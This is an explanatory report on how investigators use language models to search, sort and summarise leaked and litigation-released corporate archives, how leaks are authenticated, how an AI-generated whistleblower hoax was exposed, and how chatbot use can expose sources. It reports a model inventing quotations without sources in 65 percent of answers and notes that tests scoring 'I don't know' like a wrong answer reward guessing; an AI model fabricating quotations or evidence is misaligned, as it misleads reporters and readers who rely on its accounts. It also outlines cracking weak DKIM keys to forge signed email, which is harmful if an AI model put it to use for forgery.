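# Using language models to investigate companies' internal records and leaked documents

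## Corporate document troves and what language models do with them

A corporate document trove is a large collection of a company's internal documents that outsiders have obtained through leaks, lawsuits, regulation or settlements. Most of it is ordinary office material, such as emails, memos, slide decks, budgets and meeting minutes. Journalists, lawyers and academic researchers go through troves to establish what a company knew, when it knew it and what it did next. Much of what is known about how cigarette makers misled the public about smoking comes from such work.

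Many troves are now far too big for people to read. Since about 2023, investigators have used large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to help them search the documents.

The UCSF-JHU Opioid Industry Documents Archive shows how large corporate document collections can be. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Johns Hopkins University run the free website, partly with money from the states' legal settlements. It holds records of the drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies that local, state and tribal governments sued over the US opioid overdose crisis. In April 2023 it contained a little over 3 million documents, according to *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals*. By February 2026 it contained more than 6.6 million documents and 31 million pages, according to DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026)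 in *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*. One person reading a page a minute, forty hours a week, would need about 250 years to read it all.

A much larger release is coming under a national settlement with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family. The settlement took effect in May 2026 and requires the company and the family to publish more than 30 million further documents, which will go to the same archive, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (2026).

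### Where troves come from and who chose their contents

A leak is a set of files that someone has copied from a company without its permission and given to outsiders, usually reporters. It contains only the files the source could reach, and the company has no duty to supply the rest. *Using the power of machines to complete impossible reporting tasks* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2019) reports that the Mauritius Leaks of 2019 drew on more than 200,000 files from an offshore law firm on the island, and that more than half of them concerned Providence Life, a firm that planned retirements for European expatriates. The stories, however, were about a system that moved tax revenue from poor countries to Western corporations, so the number of files on a subject is a poor guide to its importance.

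A whistleblower disclosure comes from an insider who picks out documents to support an accusation. The distinction is blurry (the Mauritius source was a whistleblower too), but hand-picking changes what a trove can show. The historian Antoine Lentacker describes an example in *The Opioid Documents* (2021), the case of Eli Lilly's antipsychotic drug Zyprexa. Patients who had developed diabetes and other disorders on the drug sued, and Lilly produced about half a million documents under a court order that kept them secret. David Egilman, a professor who was reviewing the files for the patients' lawyers, concluded that the public had to see them. In December 2006 he sent 356 of the most incriminating to an outside attorney who had subpoenaed them, and they were on the internet by the end of the month. Eighteen months later the judge unsealed those 356 and left the rest under seal. Each of them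 may be authentic and damning, but they cannot show how common such documents were at Lilly, because Egilman chose them for being damning.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. Opposing lawyers decide what to ask for, and the company's own reviewers decide which files answer the request. Because hiding evidence carries stiff penalties, companies typically hand over an overwhelming volume of documents instead. Lawyers suing Lilly over its antidepressant Prozac in the early 1990s obtained about 750,000 pages. In such cases, Lentacker writes, law-firm staff with no training in biomedical research had to go through the boxes one by one.

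Even large collections of corporate documents are incomplete. A company may withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers, known as privileged communications. Tobacco companies pioneered the tactic of hiring lawyers to review sensitive messages so that they could claim the privilege later, and Lentacker reports that opioid manufacturers and distributors have copied it. Other documents are destroyed before anyone asks for them. In 2018 Martin Elling, a senior partner at McKinsey, the consulting firm that advised Purdue, deleted folders, documents and emails from a work laptop. The Department of Justice charged Elling with destroying records to obstruct an investigation, and Elling received a six-month sentence. Documents that companies do hand over in discovery usually stay secret, because judges issue protective orders that limit access to the parties and most private settlements provide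 for the removal and destruction of the evidence.

Public archives of corporate documents exist because some legal settlements require companies to disclose their records. The 1998 agreement between the leading cigarette makers and the US states set the pattern and helped pay for UCSF's tobacco library. Such archives have the same gaps as the lawsuits behind them. *Retail chain pharmacy opioid dispensing practices from 1997 to 2020*, a study of Walgreens records in the opioid archive, cautions that the files include only what someone had identified as relevant to litigation, and so are probably incomplete and unrepresentative. Archives also become outdated. In *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris files, the record of the company's efforts to understand addiction ends in 2006.

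The troves can also be lopsided. Endo's records alone will come to about four million documents in the opioid archive, according to Kate Tasker, director of UCSF's Industry Documents Library, in *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*. Purdue's 30 million would make up roughly four in every five documents, on the February 2026 count. A count of how often a phrase occurs "in the opioid industry" would then mostly reflect how Purdue's staff wrote. In 2021, Lentacker had a similar worry that attention to Purdue as a "useful villain" was drawing attention away from the distributors and pharmacy chains, whose records might change the story.

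Corporate documents are also imperfect evidence of what their writers believed. Daniel Akselrad and Robert Proctor of Stanford University built INDRA, a research tool for industry archives, and describe it in a paper of the same name (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026). They use the term "adversarial archives" for collections that companies gave up under duress or by court order. Cigarette makers began to realise in the 1970s that outsiders might one day read their files, and they told staff to use guarded language. Akselrad and Proctor use the term "eavescasting" for writing a memo with future discovery in mind. Proctor testifies for plaintiffs against cigarette makers and is hardly neutral about them, but the caution applies to any company that expects a lawsuit.

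### What journalists, litigators and researchers need

Two numbers describe how well a search of a trove has gone, and both depend on the idea of a responsive document: one that meets the written standard for what the search, or the discovery request, is looking for. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 emails, of which 200 discuss suspicious pharmacy orders. A program flags 250 emails as responsive and sets the rest aside. When people check its work, they find this:

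| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Set aside | 50 | 9,700 | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, here 150 of 200, or 75 percent. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are responsive, here 150 of 250, or 60 percent. Raising one tends to lower the other. A program that flagged all 10,000 emails would have perfect recall but only 2 percent precision. Accuracy is not a useful measure because responsive documents are rare, so a program that flagged nothing would classify 98 percent of the emails correctly. Lawyers call the share of responsive documents in a collection its richness, and it is often low in real troves.

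Litigators who must produce documents care most about recall. The law obliges them to hand over what the other side has properly asked for, so 50 missed emails are a breach that someone may later discover. Low precision mainly costs them money, because people must read the false hits. Lawyers who receive a production want the few dozen documents that will persuade a jury, so their needs are closer to those of journalists.

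A reporter needs a small number of true and important findings. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) notes in a review of 44 studies of AI in the field that investigative work usually starts from a hypothesis or accusation, which the evidence must then confirm or weaken. A search that finds 150 relevant emails and misses 50 may be good enough if the 150 include the one that proves the story, but printing a false claim is a serious mistake. Reporters can therefore tolerate a crude filter as long as someone reads what passes through it. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used software to cut more than 100,000 regulatory documents to about 6,000 that probably described sexual misconduct by doctors, few enough for a newsroom to read even if the filter's precision was low.

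Academic researchers look for patterns, and the evidence they need depends on the claim. DiMario and colleagues investigated why Purdue developed a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush and abuse. Their search terms returned between 8,000 and 55,000 results each, so the lead author started with the first 20 for each term. The team then narrowed the search to 80 early Purdue-related documents and followed names and projects from those to others, a method known as snowball sampling. They concluded that the company had wanted to protect its patents from generic competition. A few dozen well-chosen memos, checked against court records, can support a conclusion about one firm's motives, but not about how often drug companies reason that way.

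Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support. Akselrad and Proctor searched Exxon's documents for every use of the word "climate" and found 1,547. No company magazine from 1931 to 1991 used the word for a planet-wide system. One overlooked article would disprove that claim, and an issue that never entered the archive might too. For claims like this, researchers need the high recall that litigators need, as well as a good account of how the collection was assembled.

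### Tools before language models

Reporters began applying statistics and social-science methods to records in the 1960s, under the name computer-assisted reporting. For text, the basic tool has long been keyword search, often with operators such as AND and OR. It is fast and exact and gives true counts, but it misses documents that phrase the same idea differently. In an example from Akselrad and Proctor, a search for "phthalate migration" misses a memo that mentions only "plasticizer leaching". Keyword search is still better for code words. Cigarette companies wrote "YAS" for "young adult smoker", and a researcher who knows that can find every instance, while software that searches by meaning may not recognize the abbreviation.

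Lawyers then took up predictive coding, the early form of what they now call technology-assisted review. People label a sample of documents as responsive or not, and the software learns which features go with each label and scores the remaining documents. A US court first approved the method in 2012. ICIJ used a similar approach on more than eight million health records for the Implant Files, its 2018 investigation of medical devices. Many of the records described a death indirectly, in phrases such as "the patient expired". ICIJ trained software to recognise such language and found more than 2,100 deaths recorded as malfunctions or injuries, and journalists then checked the results.

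For the Mauritius Leaks, ICIJ worked with the AI Studio at the news outlet Quartz. Their software learned to pick out files likely to contain stories, such as tax returns full of financial detail, and queued them for reporters. John Keefe, the Quartz editor on the team, said that this turned up documents a plain text search would have missed. He also warned that "you still have to go back and double check", which applies equally to later tools.

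The Luanda Leaks followed a year later, with more than 700,000 documents about the business empire of Isabel dos Santos, daughter of a former president of Angola. Some were in English and some in Portuguese. Quartz ran every sentence through the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers called a vector, or embedding. The individual numbers have no meaning on their own, but sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together, even across languages. A search for sentences like "establishing a new corporation" found an email about corporate structure that contained the Portuguese for "a new entity for the company".

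Reporters used these vectors to search by example. They found a few sets of board minutes by hand, fed in the sentences and looked at the text with the closest vectors. The results included board papers that didn't contain the word "minutes", such as a letter authorising a proxy vote. This was a clear improvement on keyword search, but the reporters still had to work out what the documents meant.

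### What a language model adds

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction. Predictive coding needs a new set of labelled examples for each question, but a user can give a language model its task in ordinary English, such as finding every email in which someone raises a doubt about a shipment. The model can then explain its choices or draft a paragraph about what the emails have in common.

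A language model draws on patterns it retained from training and on the text the user supplies. Only the supplied text counts as evidence, but the model's prose does not show which statements come from it. A statement that the supplied documents do not support is a hallucination. When Akselrad and Proctor questioned a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, about industry archives without giving it any documents, 65 percent of its answers contained quotations that nobody could verify. None gave a document number that led to a file. One explanation they cite is that standard tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

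Supplying the documents helps a lot, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Akselrad and Proctor put the maximum for good public models at one million tokens as of August 2026. They limit their own tool to 500,000 tokens of documents because models tend to neglect material in the middle of a very long input. A search for "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a series of training conferences for the industry's spokespeople, returned 2,936 documents totalling about 66 million tokens. Akselrad and Proctor removed duplicates, the largest files and everything written after the college closed, which left 430 documents and about 423,000 tokens, within the tool's limit.

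UCSF's whole industry library is estimated at 150 million pages and 400 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens per page, the opioid archive would have contained about 80 billion tokens before the Purdue release, enough to fill 80,000 context windows of a million tokens each.

Most systems select relevant passages before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the documents into passages and stores an embedding for each. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding, often along with keyword matches, and puts them in the model's context window with an instruction to answer from them. This reduces hallucination and lets a reader trace an answer to its sources. The weak point is the selection, because if the decisive memo is not among the retrieved passages, the model will answer without it,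 and the answer may look just as complete.

A model given the right documents can still make errors, because it can faithfully report a dishonest document. Given extracts from more than a hundred issues of Exxon's employee magazines, INDRA concluded that the company had regarded climate as "actively debated but taken-seriously". The magazines did sound like that in places. Akselrad and Proctor, who knew from other scholarship that Exxon had been campaigning against the scientific consensus, call this the gullibility problem. Checking quotations against the source would not catch it, since the quotations are accurate.

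### The four jobs

Investigators now use language models mainly to find and sort documents in a trove, extract information from them and summarise them. Finding the documents relevant to a question usually involves some form of retrieval. It suits a reporter who has a new leak and does not yet know the terms its documents use. The typical failure is missing a relevant document, and nothing in the results shows the omission.

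Sorting means judging every document in a collection by the same written standard, as in legal discovery. Researchers have already tested this task on opioid documents. The model reads each document separately or in a small batch, so cost matters more than the size of the context window. It labels each document, so people can check a sample and calculate recall and precision.

Extracting means pulling specific facts such as names, dates and payments out of documents and into a table. For the Pandora Papers, a later leak about offshore companies, ICIJ had to write scripts for some files, use machine-learning software to separate forms from longer documents, and copy handwritten forms by hand. Language models do much of this work. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) writes in *Leveraging AI and Technology to Investigate Power*, which draws on a meeting of 100 journalists and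 technologists, that extraction works best when the task is narrow and the output is checked systematically.

Summarising is the newest of the four and the hardest to check. From a first batch of files on the herbicide paraquat, INDRA produced a chronology covering half a century of what the manufacturers knew about its hazards. A good chronology can save weeks, but it combines many small judgements about what matters and what follows from what, and any of them can be wrong. Speakers at the GIJN meeting warned that models guess more as tasks become more complex, and that two journalists who use the same prompt may get different results.

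## Preserving a trove and testing whether it is genuine

A language model that searches or summarises a trove treats every file in it as genuine, so an investigator first has to preserve the files as they arrived and check whether they are authentic. Preserving them is routine and can be done with free tools, but authenticating them is much harder, and respected newsrooms have got it wrong.

### Keeping an untouched original

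An investigator who receives a drive should copy it before opening anything on it, because opening a file can change the dates stored with it. Forensic examiners make a bit-for-bit copy, called an image, which keeps the deleted text, formatting and creation dates that other ways of copying may lose. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022), in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, call this the "gold standard". They wrote the guide at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for people who look after police evidence, but most of it applies equally to a newsroom or a law firm. When a leak arrives as a series of uploads, there is no drive to image, and the nearest equivalent is to keep the uploads exactly as they came, including any zip files.

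The next step is to compute a hash for every file. A hash is a short code derived from the file's contents, and changing a single bit produces a completely different code. Guttman and colleagues accept the older hashing methods MD5 and SHA-1 but prefer newer ones, because a skilled forger can build two versions of a file that share an MD5 or SHA-1 hash. The list of hashes should be kept where the people working on the files cannot alter it, such as in a printout in a safe or an email to a lawyer. If the list is stored with the files, anyone who changes a file can also replace its hash.

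Investigators then store the original offline, keep a backup in another building, and do all further work on copies. A copy with the same hash is identical to the original, so nothing is lost. The source's USB stick is a poor place to keep the files because most sticks use solid-state storage, which needs occasional power to hold its data. Guttman and colleagues allow less than a year for an unplugged solid-state drive.

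The investigator also keeps a chain of custody, a log of who received each file, when and how, and of every later transfer. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), recommends keeping items in their native format, recording any conversion and making sure the computer's clock is right. Conversions matter a great deal when a language model will read the files, because the model usually works from text that software has extracted from a scan or a spreadsheet. If each extracted text carries the hash of its source file, a reporter can trace a model's answer back to the original to check a finding before publication.

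### What a hash proves

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the first hash, but it is not evidence about anything earlier. A forged memo has a hash just as valid as a real one's, so Guttman and colleagues advise hashing evidence as close to the time of collection as possible.

A failing disk can flip a bit and cause a mismatch, so the investigator should compare the file with its backup before suspecting anyone of tampering.

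The word "authenticity" can confuse readers because OHCHR uses it as archivists do, to mean that an item has not changed since it was collected, and notes that lawyers use it differently. A reporter usually wants to know whether the company really wrote the document. Courts have their own rules for admitting digital records, but they also need some evidence that the company wrote them, and careful storage does not provide it. The problem is worst with leaks, because a company that hands over its own files in a lawsuit can hardly claim not to know where they came from.

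### Email signatures and metadata

Emails are the easiest documents to authenticate, because many mail servers sign the messages they send, usually under a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The sending server computes a hash of the message and some of its headers (lines such as the sender, date and subject) and signs that hash with a private key. The owner of the domain publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the complete message can recompute the hash and use the public key to check it against the signature.

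ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains how to check an email's DKIM signature with a free program. If the hashes match, the message is the same as the one the server sent. The reporter needs the original message file, which the source can usually download from the mail service. Ordinary forwarding strips out the headers, and the test doesn't work on a screenshot or printout.

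WikiLeaks displayed the result of this check on each email it published in 2016 from John Podesta's account, and the Associated Press used the method on another leak in 2018, according to Cryptography Engineering (2020). ProPublica had emails from Marc Kasowitz, a lawyer for Donald Trump. The server at Kasowitz's firm did not sign its mail, but Google had added a related kind of signature when the emails reached the source's Gmail account, which was enough to show that the source had not altered them.

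A failed DKIM check proves very little. Some servers add or remove a space in transit, which is enough to break the match. Companies also replace their keys from time to time, and the new public key overwrites the old one. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes an attempt to build a public registry of past keys so that people can check old leaks.

A DKIM pass ties a message only to a server, so someone else may have been typing at the sender's keyboard. In *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, one of DKIM's designers makes the more worrying point that a hacker who has stolen a company's mail has probably stolen its signing key too, and can use the key to sign invented messages with any date.

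A forger may be able to crack a DKIM key instead of stealing it. heise online's *Emails* reports that researchers examined the mail settings of a million popular domains in mid-2024 and found that almost half of the DKIM keys were 1,024 bits or shorter. The researchers cracked a 512-bit key on a rented server for about 8 euros and sent an email with a forged signature. SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* says the DKIM standard still permits 1,024-bit keys but advises against them. John D. Cook's blog's *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number of the type these keys depend on in September 2026, so 1,024 bits is no longer safe against a forger with a lot of computing power. Someone who cracks an old key today could sign a message and date it to the years when the company used that key. This is another reason to record hashes on arrival, since they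 show that a file already existed on that day.

Bloomberg News (2025) used these methods to vet thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Signatures still validated for roughly 45 percent of the messages from 2013 to 2022, when DKIM was common. For older messages the reporters relied on metadata, the information that a file carries about itself. An email's headers record the results of checks that mail servers ran at the time, and fewer than 1 percent of those were failures. *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025) quotes the team as saying that they also looked for headers that mentioned a verification method from a later period, and found none. The reporters compared the contents with public information and interviewed people involved. Bloomberg concluded that it had strongly authenticated part of the collection and had found no meaningful evidence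 of fakery in the rest. It did find signs that someone had deleted emails, so the collection was apparently genuine but incomplete.

### The source and the company

Slide decks, PDFs and spreadsheets usually have no signature. Anyone can edit their metadata, such as the author's name and creation date, so it is more useful for catching a careless forgery than for supporting the authenticity of a genuine file.

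Investigators then have to rely on older tests. They can check whether the document agrees with court filings, announcements and other records known to be real, but agreement is weak evidence because a forger can read the same records. A much stronger test is to find a detail that no outsider could have known when the document arrived, such as the name of an unannounced project, and have someone independent confirm it. Former employees are often the best judges of whether a document looks and sounds right. Investigators also need to know who the source is and whether that person could have had access to the file.

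The Wire, an Indian news site, appeared to have done much of this in October 2022, when it reported that Instagram's owner, Meta, let an official of India's ruling party remove posts at will. Its source had shown it a work badge and pay slips. After Meta called the internal document a fabrication, The Wire published an angry email from a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, which a second source had sent within seven minutes of being asked. It then released a video of the email passing a DKIM check, and messages from two outside experts confirming the result.

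All of this evidence proved unreliable. Platformer's *Inside the messy fight between Meta and The Wire* noted that the email sounded nothing like Stone. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Meta, pointed out that a simple script can print "signature ok" on a screen. Pixel Envy's *It Appears the Wire Is Still Getting Duped by Fake Meta Documentation* found that the signature in the video lacked a field that genuine signatures from Meta's domain contain. Another video showed the source logging in to what looked like an internal Instagram site, but Meta said that someone had created the site on a free trial three days after the first article. Finally, the two experts wrote to an editor that they had never examined anything. The Wire (2022) retracted the stories on October 23 and filed a police complaint against a consultant who had worked on them. The consultant admitted errors but blamed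 the sources, and it remains unclear who forged what.

The badge, the pay slips and the signature test were all reasonable kinds of evidence, but it was a mistake to rely on the person who supplied the documents for proof that they were real. An editor with the original message file could have settled that question in minutes by running the DKIM program on another computer.

The company's response can also help show whether a document is genuine, though companies have reasons to deny damaging stories. GIJN's *Lessons from a Retracted Investigation in India* reports that Narasimhan Ram, a former editor of The Hindu, advises pausing when a denial is unusually detailed or when the company calls the evidence fake. Most corporate denials are vaguer. Platformer observed that Meta often confirms that leaked documents are authentic, and that it had never denied the existence of Xcheck, the real programme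 at the centre of The Wire's story. Meta's denial of that story included specific claims that others could check, such as that the web address on the leaked report was not in use.

### The food-delivery hoax

Whoever forged The Wire's evidence had to write the email, build the website and make the videos. By January 2026 that kind of work had become very easy. On January 2 a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted an apparent confession by a software engineer at an unnamed food-delivery company. The writer alleged that the company slowed down standard orders to make priority delivery look faster, and that it gave drivers a hidden "desperation score" so it could offer the neediest ones less money. The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views.

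Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter, messaged the writer and got an answer within minutes. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the writer sent a photograph of an Uber Eats badge with the name obscured. The next morning Newton received an 18-page report titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It bore the name of Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division" and a date in October 2024, and every page had a "Confidential" watermark.

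The report fooled Newton at first because it was full of charts and formulas, it resembled many real AI papers, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. Some of it was odd even to a lay reader. Although it was about the design of a scoring system, it also supported every other accusation in the Reddit post, including evasion of regulators, and it eventually proposed listening to drivers through their phones for sounds of crying.

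Meanwhile, the supposed whistleblower said that other reporters had the document and asked when Newton would publish. When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could explain the report, the supposed whistleblower replied, "Not really."

Newton then checked the badge. Google's image generator hides a watermark called SynthID in the pictures it makes, and Google's chatbot, Gemini, can look for it. According to Gemini, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The writer replied "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the account on the messaging app a few hours later.

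Other checks also suggested a hoax. Newton showed the report to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who said that companies run experiments and describe the results in narrow documents, and do not write down sinister plans for exploiting people. The poster's private messages and Reddit replies were much more poorly written than the original post. Uber confirmed that Uber Eats-branded badges do not exist, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, which quotes The Verge. The hoaxer had also sent a document to at least one other reporter, at the newsletter Hard Reset, according to Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*. Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some outlets had already given the allegations credence.

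The watermark was the clearest piece of evidence, but Newton was lucky to get it. The check works only on images from Google's own tools. A clean result would not have shown that the image was genuine, because the hoaxer could have used a different generator. Gemini's wording covered editing as well as generation, so a real employee who had used a Google tool to hide a name might also have triggered a positive result, though the watermark would probably not have covered most of the picture. The watermark showed that the source was dishonest, but it proved nothing about the 18-page report. The main evidence against the report was the engineer's reading of it. Asking for a name and a colleague would have worked whatever software the hoaxer had used.

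### When detail was expensive

Newton writes that for most of his career the report would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. Few people would spend weeks on a technical paper just to trick a reporter. Now, he writes, a hoaxer can generate the report in minutes and the badge in seconds.

A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that 100 people a year tell a newsroom that they are company insiders, and 10 of them are. Five of the real insiders send a detailed internal document. When forging such a document took weeks, perhaps one of the 90 impostors would do it, so five of the six documents would be genuine. If forging takes minutes and 45 impostors do it, only five of the 50 documents are genuine, and a reporter can no longer infer much from the detail in them.

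How hard a trove would be to forge has never been a safe guide to whether it is genuine. In 2022 Devesh Kumar, the reporter who ran The Wire's signature check, argued that nobody could have forged the documents, the videos and the website within four days. Bloomberg's reporters argued more carefully in 2025 that it would be difficult to fabricate so many emails with consistent metadata spanning two decades. That is still a fair point about thousands of messages that also match outside records, but it is weaker than it was because software can now produce consistent material in bulk. Investigators therefore have to rely more on signatures.

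Fakes also take reporters' time away from real leads. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now swamp reporters with evidence credible enough to need checking. He noted that Russian influence operations already use this tactic.

### What a model can and cannot check

Many forgeries contain small inconsistencies, and a language model is good at looking for them. An investigator can give it known genuine documents along with the new ones and ask it to list every difference in email addresses, job titles, department names, date formats and page layout. It can also pick out references to products or people that postdate the document. When The Verge gave Gemini the fake badge, it flagged that an engineer's badge would be more likely to have the Uber logo than the Uber Eats one, and that some of the words were slightly out of line. Uber's statement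 later confirmed the point about the logo.

Each item on such a list is only a lead, because a mismatch can have an innocent explanation. One of Meta's objections to the Stone email was that it came from an outdated address, but other reporters had received messages from that address six weeks earlier, because Meta was still switching domains. A check that finds no mismatches is also weak evidence that a document is genuine, since a forger can run the same check and fix whatever it finds. Uploading a real employee's badge to a commercial chatbot would give it to another company, which is a serious matter when the source is confidential.

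Detectors of AI-written text are much less useful. The Verge ran the Reddit post through several. Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram rated it as likely AI-generated, as did Gemini and Claude, while ZeroGPT and QuillBot classified it as human-written. ChatGPT gave no clear verdict. Even a perfect detector would not establish whether a document is genuine. As some Slashdot commenters pointed out, a real whistleblower might have a chatbot rewrite a complaint to disguise its style. Office workers use the same tools, so a genuine memo from 2025 may well be largely machine-written. A forgery can also be written without AI, as those of earlier decades were.

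### Forgeries inside a genuine trove

Someone can also slip a few forgeries into a large set of real documents. Newton gives the example of the 2017 French presidential election, when Russian military intelligence leaked a mix of real and fake emails related to Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the final vote. The real emails made the fake ones more believable.

Testing a random sample gives almost no protection against a few forgeries mixed into a genuine trove. If someone adds three forged emails to 10,000 genuine ones, a reporter who authenticates 100 emails chosen at random has only about a 3 percent chance of testing any of the fakes. But the fakes are quite likely to end up in the story, because forgers write them to be sensational and a model asked for the most incriminating emails will tend to put them at the top. Investigators therefore have to authenticate every document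 that a finding depends on, even if the rest of the trove appears genuine. An unsigned email that is far more explicit than the signed ones around it deserves particular suspicion.

A simpler trick is to invent a document and claim it came from a real release. In early February 2026, after the US Justice Department had published files on Epstein, a supposed Epstein email quoting a racist remark by Trump spread on social media. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, searched the department's website without finding it, and noticed that the image referred to an internet domain registered months after Epstein's death. Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, searched for an email in which Epstein appeared to discuss founding Bitcoin and did not find it either, although several real documents in the files mention Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. A failed search is not conclusive, because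 search tools can miss text in scanned pages, so the domain's registration date was the stronger evidence. Both searches were possible only because the files were public. When a trove stays private, the newsroom that holds it has to be able to say whether a document circulating online is in its collection.

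## Protecting sources and confidential files when a model reads them

A model can read a file only once the file is on the computer where the model runs. For most users that computer belongs to an AI company, so a reporter who asks a chatbot to summarise a leaked memo gives the company a copy. Investigators therefore need to decide where the model will run before they load any documents, because the wrong choice can expose a source or break a court order.

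### Where the model runs

| Where the model runs | What the provider holds | What a subpoena could reach | How the company under investigation could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Everything the user types or uploads, often with a right to train on it | The provider's stored chats and the user's own devices | By demanding the chats in a lawsuit |
| Business service under contract | The same text, within limits the contract sets | Whatever the provider has not deleted, and the user's devices | The same way, with less left to find |
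| Open-weight model on the user's machine | Nothing | The user's devices | By hacking the machine, or through other software that copies files to the internet |
| Machine with no network | Nothing | The user's devices | By getting hold of the machine or its disk |

Consumer chatbots are the free or cheap public versions of products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, by Halgand-Mishra, head of the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, cites a Stanford study of six large US providers, all of which used customers' chats to train their models by default.

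Stored chats can also end up in court. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing it over copyright. The court rejected OpenAI's offer to produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the court: OpenAI had to produce only a sample of its tens of billions of logs, with identifying details removed, under an order limiting how the plaintiffs could use them. These measures protect ordinary users fairly well, but they would do less for someone who had pasted in a confidential memo, because the memo would still be recognisable without the user's name.

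A lawyer warned at a Signals Network event that a company trying to identify a whistleblower could ask for chat logs too. If the company under investigation is an AI developer, it doesn't need to ask, because anyone who uses its chatbot on its leaked files is sending them back to it. Several whistleblowers have come to the Signals Network because ChatGPT recommended it, so a reporter should ask a new source early on what they have already told a chatbot.

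A business AI service still receives the text that users enter, but the provider promises in a contract not to train on it and usually to delete it on request. Quick deletion is the most useful term, because a provider cannot hand over what it no longer has, although a court can order it to stop deleting. Customers largely have to trust these promises. Columbia Journalism Review's *Should AI Write My Headline* points out that only the AI company knows what happens to text entered into a commercial model. The Associated Press has a licensing agreement with OpenAI but still urges its journalists not to put confidential material into AI tools.

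Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so no provider gets a copy of the documents. However, models small enough for a laptop are weaker than the best commercial ones. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US non-profit that trains journalists in digital security, suggests in its column *Ask a security trainer* that a newsroom might ban cloud processing of confidential documents but allow local programs such as LM Studio and GPT4All. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text model that also runs locally, can transcribe recorded interviews.

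A computer running a local model may still be online, and other programs on it may be sending files out. The Foundation warns that companies now build AI tools into ordinary software, such as Gemini in Google's products. A reporter who has never opened a chatbot could expose a memo by saving it in the wrong folder. Disconnecting the machine from every network removes that risk, but the reporter then has to move the files, the model and the results on a drive. That inconvenience is probably worth it when a source could go to prison.

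Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, is working on a compromise between cloud and local models. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* describes his service, Confer, which encrypts conversations with a key stored on the user's device.

### Working backwards from a story to its source

Even when reporters handle the files carefully, the published story can still expose a source. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff feed in the text of published articles about the company's internal affairs. The system, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, suggests files or channels that contain the published information and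 shows who had access to them.

A company could identify a source by checking which employees opened every document used in a story. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company has 5,000 employees and a story draws on three documents, which 500, 200 and 100 of them have opened. If those groups were unrelated, the expected number of employees who had opened all three by chance would be 0.4, so the source might be the only person who had. Real groups overlap more because colleagues share documents, so the list of possible sources would be longer, but each additional document can still narrow it.

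Companies could already search their systems for a quoted sentence and check the access logs to see who had opened the document. With a language model, they can also match a paraphrase to the original, much as the Luanda Leaks reporters found documents by meaning.

The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. It is also unclear what makes this version of ChatGPT special, though The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently described an internal agent with access to Slack and Google Docs that could do the job. There is no public evidence of how often the system identifies the wrong person. Access logs will be misleading when the source learned something in a meeting or saw it on a colleague's screen.

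A request for comment that quotes a document at length can help a company trace the source before the story is published, because its security team can search for the quoted text. It is safer for reporters to describe the claims in their own words and withhold the document.

### Identifying people from what they write

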